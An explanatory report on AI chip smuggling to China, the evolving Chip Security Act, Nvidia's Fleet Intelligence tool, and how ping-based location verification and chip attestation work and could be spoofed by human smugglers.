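# Can AI chips be made to enforce export controls? The dispute over confidentiality and circumvention

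## Why enforcement turned to the chips themselves

AI chips are the processors that data centres use to train and run large AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them, including the H100 and the newer Blackwell series. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, arguing that they would help the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services. Smugglers have still moved large numbers of them there, and some American lawmakers and researchers now want to build part of the enforcement into the chips. Chips might be designed to prove their location to an outside party, or to run only where US law allows them.

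### What the United States restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Its October 2022 rule required a licence to send chips above certain performance thresholds to China, and BIS denied those licences by default. The rule's stated concerns were "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", intelligence work and surveillance (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

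Nvidia responded with chips that fell just below the thresholds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the company made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers by slowing the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS closed that gap in 2023 by also counting a chip's total processing performance and its performance density. Nvidia then released the H20. BIS required a licence for it in April 2025, then approved sales in August in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS loosened the controls further by moving the stronger H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The law firm Pillsbury says this policy carries a 25% fee for the US government.

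Policy towards third countries has been just as unsteady. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant to stop chips reaching China through other countries, but never enforced it. A new BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion (the movement of a legally exported chip to an unauthorised country or user). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

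### Where BIS loses sight of a chip

BIS learns from a licence application who is buying and where the goods are going. After export, it depends largely on companies to screen their customers, look for red flags and report violations. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue that exporters know little about their own distribution networks and have little incentive to learn more. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proof that a company knew of a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so, so a company risks less by not knowing.

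BIS also has few people to check for itself. When Grunewald and Fist wrote, it had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Its 2024 enforcement budget was $55 million, less than the profit Grunewald and Fist estimate smugglers made from three reported cases that year. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what BIS may investigate in China.

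Gerut reports that Congress has approved an additional $44 million for the agency, and that the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which would double the export control workforce. More officers could make more visits, but a visit establishes only where a chip was on that day, and smugglers have learned to plan for these visits.

### The route of a diverted chip

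Even without smugglers, the supply chain for AI chips is long. Nvidia typically sells its chips to companies such as Supermicro, which assemble them into servers, usually with eight chips each. The servers then go to cloud providers and AI laboratories, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers.

Grunewald and Fist retell a case that the technology news site The Information reconstructed from interviews and procurement documents. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. It ordered them through a broker in Malaysia, who helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address so that the buyer would appear to be local. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, according to a passage of the original reporting in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The broker had rented space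 in a Malaysian data centre to hold the chips during the inspection, and some weeks later they were shipped to China.

An inspector who visited that data centre before the chips were moved could have accurately reported that the company was registered, the building was real and the chips were in it. A single check could not catch a later move. Proposals for chips to carry out continuing checks are meant to fill that gap.

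Other schemes differ mostly in how they disguise the shipments. Sellers have told reporters that they relabel them as tea or toys. Merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia have sent servers to Hong Kong and then over the border to Shenzhen. In Florida, prosecutors say that a fake property company in Tampa was a front for sending 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Routine compliance checks do stop some attempts. Gerut describes three people who allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million through phony buyers in Thailand, but one supplier's compliance controls blocked the purchase. A later order for 500 servers also failed. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so sellers have little to hide once the chips are there.

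### How many chips

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, so each published total comes from a model. In an October 2023 paper for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist guessed that smugglers would get hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or plausibly a few thousand. In their 2025 paper, they give a median estimate of around 140,000 for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and judge it more likely than not that the total passed 100,000.

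To reach those figures, they split smuggling into two pathways and broke each into factors, such as how many vendors sell banned chips and how many each sells in a year. They took values for these factors from press reports, then weighted the pathways by probability and combined them. Separately, they looked for evidence of a market on three Chinese online platforms and found 132 listings for controlled chips, some of which they suspect were fake. They estimate that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the computing capacity for AI training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%.

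Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, published a newer estimate in April 2026. Its median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch converts chips into H100s by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so one Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100.

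Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. For the export side, it listed alleged diversions, reduced the total to account for false or overstated allegations, and then scaled it up to include undetected cases. Its median assumption was that about a quarter of diversion is detected. This method gave a median of about 530,000. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the volume each handles and added an allowance for chips that bypass these vendors, which gave a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI also compared its results with those of Grunewald and Fist and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

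| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 | H100-equivalents, total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses the figure above | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

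The agreement between these rows is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its vendor model from the same paper. Epoch AI's export-side estimate is more independent, but about nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in its list of cases come from two sets of allegations, one in an indictment over servers made by Supermicro and the other in press reports about the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Neither has been through a trial. The estimate also depends on an assumed detection rate, which is a judgement influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Still, it seems unlikely that the real total is in the low tens of thousands, because both sets of allegations would have to be almost wholly wrong and very little smuggling could have escaped notice.

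Counts based on documents are much smaller but better supported. In a September report drawing on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate filings, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, totaling about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Its other finding concerned the ownership of Megaspeed, which may have ties to China. C4ADS says these results almost certainly understate the true volume because it covered only six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents.

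Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, so the procurement records cannot settle the argument about scale. They are more useful for showing who ends up with the chips. In C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology obtained four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Buyers often include such chips in large orders for many products, where American regulators are less likely to notice them. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies that included army units and defence universities. These are close to the users BIS had in mind in 2022.

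### Nvidia's denial and its admission

Nvidia long denied that AI chips were being diverted. On 17 May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) reports that he based this partly on the hardware's weight and size. A Grace Blackwell system, which can contain 72 AI chips, weighs nearly two tons and will not fit in a backpack. He added that Nvidia's customers knew the rules and monitored themselves carefully. The argument about weight does not apply to the reported cases, in which smugglers mostly shipped smaller servers as commercial freight.

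Huang gave a different account to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said that, "regretfully", he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement that Nvidia's chips had been smuggled into China. He also testified that he had learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into possible diversion by Megaspeed. His denial in Taipei came later, though an investigation is not proof of diversion. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that when Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him over Nvidia's earlier assurances, he replied, "It was not a lie". Huang still holds that Nvidia complied with the export rules and never knowingly diverted a chip.

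Huang explained that the chips go astray "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (AP, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Grunewald and Fist had described much the same gap eighteen months earlier. Nvidia and its critics disagree about who is to blame for the gap, but they now agree that smuggling occurs, and the argument has shifted to what would stop it.

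### Reporting and restricting

Grunewald and Fist point out that AI chips, unlike other sensitive goods such as highly enriched uranium, are digital computers, so their designers can add functions that help with enforcement. A hardware-enabled mechanism is such a function, built into the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that controls it), that either reports facts about the chip or limits its use.

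Reporting can cover a chip's identity, location and use. A chip can prove its identity by attestation, which means signing a message with its device key, a secret number that no other chip holds. Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner or exporter says it is. Grunewald and Fist propose a version in which owners would periodically prove that their chips are not in China. Telemetry is the operating data that a chip sends out, such as its temperature, power draw and errors. It can give some indication of how hard the chip is working and on what.

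Restricting a chip changes how it behaves. An operating licence is a digital permission that someone must renew, and the chip slows or stops when the permission runs out. Geofencing would automatically limit the chip's functions outside an authorised area.

If a chip only reports its location, a smuggled one keeps working, and any consequence depends on people acting on the report. BIS might trace the exporter responsible, or Nvidia might refuse to sell to that buyer again. A mechanism that restricts the chip's use could make a smuggled chip useless without anyone having to find it, but it would also make it possible for an outsider or an error to stop a lawful customer's machine. Geofencing also needs a trustworthy location report before it can act, so any weakness in the report also weakens the geofencing. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill before Congress, mainly concerns location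 reporting.

Critics object mainly on two grounds, confidentiality and circumvention. They argue that customers would have to tell a manufacturer or a government where their machines are, and perhaps what they do with them. They also argue that determined smugglers would falsify or block the checks, or obtain computing power by routes the checks do not cover, while honest customers bore the burden.

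## What the Chip Security Act asks and what Nvidia already does

The *Chip Security Act* (2025) would make the Commerce Department require some form of check on AI chips sold abroad, to show whether they have ended up somewhere forbidden. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate bill (S. 1705), and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version (H.R. 3447). Both bills were introduced in May 2025. The sponsors have since rewritten the legislation several times, mostly to give Commerce more time and more choice.

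The clauses described here come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the Act dated 28 June 2026 that Huizenga offered to add to the annual defence bill. Congressional negotiators included the Act in the merged defence bill they released on 8 December and may have changed details.

### Which chips, and by when

The Act covers advanced AI chips (classified as 3A090 under US export rules), computers that contain them (4A090) and some related categories, if the maker designed or marketed the product for data centres. It does not cover gaming cards, ordinary central processors or the switches that route traffic between machines. Its chip security requirements would also not apply to a factory that only makes chips to another company's design.

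The requirement takes effect when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The Act would not cover chips already abroad until their owners resold or moved them, and it would do nothing about the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably taken into China. It also exempts chips inside the United States. If a front company in Florida bought servers and shipped them out illegally, as prosecutors allege in the Tampa case, those chips would carry an electronic check only if the manufacturer had chosen to include one in its domestic products.

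The Commerce Department must begin assessing possible mechanisms on the day the Act becomes law, and within 210 days it must tell Congress which ones it plans to propose. Draft regulations are due after 270 days and a final rule after one year, which is also the deadline for the requirement itself. If the president signs the defence bill in December 2026, exporters could have until December 2027 to comply. Older descriptions of the bill give a 180-day deadline, which comes from the 2025 text and would have fallen in June 2027.

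By the one-year deadline, each exported chip must have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others Commerce adds. The mechanism need only go as far as Commerce recommends to Congress, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies, and it must explain how the rules would work in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

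Commerce could waive the requirements altogether, but only if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export control powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### What counts as a check

The June text does not require Commerce to choose electronic tracking. One accepted method is a periodic audit or inventory at the site where the chips are supposed to be. Another is for a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable to declare periodically that it can account for all of its chips. The bill calls this declaration an attestation, but it is unrelated to the cryptographic attestation that a chip produces. An American company using this method must certify that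 it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

The bill also accepts ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server at a known location (a landmark server) sends the chip a challenge and calculates the chip's maximum possible distance from the time it takes to reply. Commerce may approve other methods, or combinations of methods, if they show with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

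These options would improve on present practice by very different amounts. The Malaysian broker described earlier had planned around an inspection by Nvidia's staff. Rehman (2026), who compared versions of the bill but has no legal training, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The wording does permit scheduled audits, although Commerce could require surprise visits in its regulations. If Commerce accepted scheduled audits alone, the Act might do little more than increase the frequency of the kind of visits smugglers have already learned to manage.

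### Reporting diversion

The June text also changes what an exporter might have to report. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, required a licence holder to notify BIS promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. A company that did not look for such information would rarely have any to report. Grunewald and Fist found much the same weakness in the existing rules.

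The newer wording sets a stricter test, under which failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted triggers the duty to report. A chip that stopped responding would have to be reported after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, even without evidence of smuggling. But the June amendment provides only that Commerce's final rule "may include" such a duty, so the department could leave it out.

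The bill would also let Commerce verify the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a register of where each chip is and who uses it. Commerce could require designers, manufacturers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. The register is optional, as it was in the 2025 text, so the sponsors did not weaken the bill on this point. Rehman argues that it should be compulsory.

### Further mechanisms, kill switches and geofencing

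Within two years of the Act becoming law, and then annually for three years, Commerce must study whether to strengthen the first set of mechanisms. The study must cover how well each method resists tampering, what it would cost, whether it would slow the chip or introduce new vulnerabilities, and how much someone would have to spend to defeat it at scale. The department may then require the stronger mechanisms within two years of finishing the study, which in the slowest case would be about four years after the Act became law. Commerce must prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks in this work.

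The 2025 bill went further, asking Commerce to examine "workload verification", meaning checks on what kind of computing a chip is doing, and ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips function. The second item could have included slowing or disabling a smuggled chip remotely. Neither is on the June 2026 list, although Commerce may still examine any other method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

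Under the June text, nothing in the Act may be construed to "direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. The Act also does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

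This clause is weaker than a ban because it leaves open whether Commerce may choose to do what the Act does not direct it to do. A neighbouring clause also preserves the department's other enforcement powers. A court might still read the first clause as a sign that Congress did not want such mechanisms, and the removal of the 2025 wording on modifying chips would support that reading. For now, it is fair to describe the Act as a reporting measure that does not call for a kill switch, but not as a law that prohibits one.

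### How the bill changed

Most of the loosening began well before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, already listed audits and company certifications as accepted methods. By the end of August, a further House draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, had extended the main deadline to one year. The committee's version kept that deadline, and Huizenga's June amendment gave Commerce still more discretion.

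| | Introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What an exported chip must have | Location verification | A mechanism to verify whether it was diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, as far as Commerce's recommendations go |
| Duty to report | Compulsory, within 180 days | Compulsory, within one year | Commerce may include it |
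| Study of further mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| Requiring the further mechanisms | Commerce "shall", if it finds them appropriate | Commerce "may" | Commerce "may" |

The change in the second row matters most. The May 2025 terms required every covered chip to have a function that verified its location. Under the later terms, a chip without one could comply if its owner submitted to audits or made acceptable declarations.

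The committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote that afternoon. The bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Supermicro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

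Supporters also presented the bill as Trump administration policy. In a statement from Rep. Huizenga's office, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, said the bill advanced the president's AI Action Plan "by implementing location verification". The plan, published in July 2025, recommended that agencies explore location verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The bill goes further than the plan, which did not call for a legal requirement.

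In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, put the bill's cost to the government at $12 million from 2026 to 2031. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) assumes that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees. It also expects very few additional people and companies to face penalties, a low forecast given the scale of smuggling estimated earlier.

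CBO found that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year. This figure covers only the duty to give Commerce information when a company does not need an export licence. It excludes the part of the bill that worries the industry most, any chip-checking mechanism that a company must install to obtain or keep a licence, because the relevant budget law does not count that as a mandate.

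### Where the bill stands

The Act's route into law is now the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three export control bills to the final package on 3 December. Huang testified before Scott's committee the same day.

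The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The other two bills in it are the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass all three within days, with bipartisan support. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the package on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers, and none of it was law as of that date. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) notes concern that tying the defence bill to a temporary year-end budget measure could raise the risk of a government shutdown.

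### Fleet Intelligence

While Congress debated the bill, Nvidia built a tool that does part of what it would require. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had developed software to verify the location of its chips and had demonstrated it privately. That month, Nvidia announced an opt-in service that data centre operators could install to monitor their own chips. It made the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026.

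At first, operators used the tool to manage their machines better. Nvidia later began to attach commercial conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. One of them is Megaspeed, the Singaporean company at the centre of the diversion allegations. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and that Nvidia described the requirement as a way to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". In the same announcement, Nvidia said it would apply the Commerce Department's new remote access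 rules to servers worldwide.

IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool that verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it was looking for a chief compliance officer from outside the company, who would report to Huang and the board. It made these announcements three days before Huang's Senate hearing, and the timing was probably not a coincidence.

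The tool covers more than 100,000 data centre chips and combines telemetry from servers with measurements of communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2025 alone is nearly three times that number. The existing coverage dates from a period when most operators could decline to take part, and a company planning to divert its chips had strong reason to decline.

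The new requirement should reach some of those companies, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no start date. The requirement also leaves out universities, ordinary companies and resellers, which are not neoclouds, and the Chinese research institutes in the C4ADS records obtained their chips through small suppliers. Other chip designers are not part of the scheme. Because the obligation comes from Nvidia's own sales policy, Nvidia can change it or make exceptions without asking Congress or BIS. The Act would cover every company that exports the listed chips, and violations would carry the penalties of US export control law. But it might let a company comply by audit alone, whereas Nvidia is requiring its neocloud customers to run the electronic check.

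### The claim that a mandate is infeasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group whose members include Nvidia, wrote letters about the bill in July 2025 and March 2026. In the second, it opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Rehman assumes that pressure from the SIA lengthened the bill's deadlines. The first looser draft came in the same month as the July letter, but that does not show that the letter caused the change.

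Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act and plans a separate bill on licensing chips, says he has heard something different in private. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, he said Nvidia representatives had told him the company could technically implement the Act's requirements. He recalled that when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that "they never put anything in writing", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

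This is one supporter's recollection of unrecorded conversations. Even if it is accurate, saying that Nvidia could comply with the Act does not mean that it could locate every chip electronically. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the Act can be met through inspections, company attestations or ping-based signals, and Nvidia already inspects some large orders. Foster's account also doesn't cover how accurate an electronic check would be, what it would cost or how well it would withstand an operator who tried to cheat. It doesn't show that the SIA was insincere either, because the association speaks for many companies, and some of them may have no equivalent of Fleet Intelligence.

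Nvidia's public conduct is better evidence of whether location checks are feasible. The company runs them on more than 100,000 chips and is about to require them for a whole class of foreign customers, so it cannot easily claim they are impossible. "New" and "untested" were fairer descriptions when the SIA made its statement, which was two months before the general release of Fleet Intelligence. The bill has also moved towards the industry's position, and a general claim of infeasibility fails against the June text. That text requires only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, allows methods that involve no electronics and does not direct Commerce to mandate hardware changes for location checks.

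A narrower version of the objection is still plausible. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That would be enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell one data centre from another in the same city. The tool has also run mainly for operators who chose to install it, so its success so far shows only that it works in ordinary conditions. To serve the Act's purpose, it must also work when the person controlling the server wants it to give the wrong answer.

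## How a chip's location is measured

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If a landmark server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply within five milliseconds, the chip cannot be in China, whatever its owner has declared.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed using the technique to enforce export controls. Computer scientists had developed most earlier versions to check whether cloud companies kept customers' data in the promised country. US export rules have since mentioned the technique too. According to *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a funder's call for prototypes, the rules suggested that data centre operators could prove compliance by showing "ping times to nearby secure servers".

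Brass and Aarne say that finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world is hard, and they list several unsolved problems with it. They say export controls mostly require showing only that a chip is outside a restricted country, which is easier because a rough location is often enough.

### Why satellite positioning is a poor fit

A GPS receiver is an alternative that can fix a position to within a few metres, but satellite signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). They are also easy to fake. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a cheap transmitter can imitate them and make a receiver report the wrong place. Brass and Aarne cite one group that did this for about $200, and a University of Texas team that steered a yacht off course without the ship's instruments detecting it. A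 smuggler would find this easier than the Texas team did because the receiver would be inside the smuggler's own building.

Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast signals that a receiver can authenticate. An unsigned design document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests using them as a supplement for data centres near a restricted border. The document builds on Brass and Aarne's proposal and draws on interviews with seven professors. But owners would have to install antennas, and Brass and Aarne warn that even protected satellite signals might be vulnerable to replay, in which someone records a genuine signal and plays it back.

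A chip could also report its network address, or the wifi routers and phone masts within range, for a verifier to look up. An operator can fake these with a virtual private network or a programmable radio. One researcher faked a location this way for less than $120.

Brass and Aarne put the usual precision of GPS at 3 to 100 metres, of methods based on nearby networks at 50 to 500 metres in cities, and of timing at 10 to 1,000 kilometres. They still prefer timing for export controls because an operator can easily delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light could have carried it.

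### Proving which chip replied

A fast reply is little evidence of a chip's location if any computer could have sent it. An operator might use an ordinary server in Singapore to answer for chips that are in Shenzhen. The chip therefore has to prove its identity through attestation.

The maker gives each chip a device key during manufacture and issues a certificate with a matching public key. The chip signs a message by combining it mathematically with the device key. Anyone who holds the certificate can check the signature, but only the chip can produce it. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, where it is very small and hard to remove.

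Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell data centre chips already use attestation for another purpose. They can supply a signed report showing that a chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, which some cloud customers want when they send it sensitive data. This is part of what Nvidia calls confidential computing, a mode that protects data while a chip is working on it. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes a location check that uses mobile phone networks. Nvidia's attestation does not show where a chip is, as the paper points out, so the timed exchange is needed to provide that information.

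The check depends on the device key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, think someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key, and propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead.

### The timed exchange

In its simplest form, the exchange has four steps.

1. The landmark server generates a random number, notes the time and sends the number to the chip as a challenge.
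2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends back the signature.
3. The server notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the chip's certificate.
4. If the signature is valid, the server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The server must send a new number each time. If it reused numbers, an operator could collect the chip's signatures in advance, store them on a computer near the landmark and send them back quickly after the chip had left. The server does all the timing, so the chip does not need an accurate clock.

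Some designs reverse the roles and have the chip measure its distance from several servers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus warns that the operator of a private data centre could impersonate Google's servers, and the chip would calculate that it was 5 milliseconds from Google. The servers therefore have to prove their identity as well. This matters most for geofencing, where the chip itself might act on the result.

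Most AI chips cannot run the network software themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server handles the connection. The design document specifies that this processor should only pass on messages that the AI chip has signed, and should have no access to the device key. The owner must also open the data centre's firewall to the landmarks. Each landmark sets up an encrypted connection with the chip, then sends a series of pings, typically 20, and keeps the shortest reply time. Congestion can add to a reply time but never reduce it below the travel time, so the fastest reply gives the best estimate.

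### From time to distance

The calculation is short:

maximum distance = *v* × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

Here *v* is the speed of the signal. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre, because glass slows it down. The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip's owner has declared that the chip is there too. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away. The table leaves out processing time.

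| Round-trip time | Maximum distance at vacuum speed | Maximum distance at fibre speed | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km | No |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only with a link faster than ordinary fibre |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | 4,000 km | Yes |

The 5 ms reply rules out Shenzhen and the rest of mainland China, but it does not prove that the chip is in Singapore, since much of Malaysia and part of Indonesia also lie within 750 km. The 40 ms reply could be from a chip in Shenzhen or from a chip with a badly configured connection in the building next to the landmark.

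*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls timing "one-sided evidence" for this reason. A quick reply can show that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow one cannot show that it is in a forbidden country. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, says BIS has no idea which exported chips to investigate first. He says location checks could let it set aside those that had very likely not been smuggled and concentrate on the rest.

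Brass and Aarne illustrate this with published ping times between real data centres. They imagine a Japanese company that has bought a controlled chip, with the nearest landmark in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, they take the one-way time as 4.665 ms, which at fibre speed gives a maximum distance of 933 km and makes a location in China implausible. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the time rises to 24.24 ms and the maximum distance to 4,848 km, so the chip could be in China. Ping tools normally report round-trip times, and if these figures are round-trip times, both distances should be half as large. The conclusion would still hold, because Shanghai is within about 2,400 km of Osaka.

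### The cost of a cautious bound

The strength of the result depends on which of the two speeds is used. Ordinary internet traffic runs through fibre, so a bound at fibre speed is usually correct. But part of a route might use radio or a laser link between satellites, which carry signals at close to the vacuum speed. An operator with such a link could keep the chip further away than the fibre calculation allows. No signal can exceed the vacuum speed, so a bound based on it holds even against an operator with unlimited money.

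Assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum makes the circle's radius 50% larger, so the server fails to clear more lawful chips. After trying this speed on real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought that chips might fail to answer fast enough in more than half of cases, even when they were fairly close to a landmark. *AI Compute Governance*, a blog post that works through exercises with their method, also identifies frequent false positives as a problem. A failure to clear a lawful chip is a false alarm only if officials treat "not cleared" as "probably smuggled". It does less harm if they treat it as a reason to test again from a nearer landmark.

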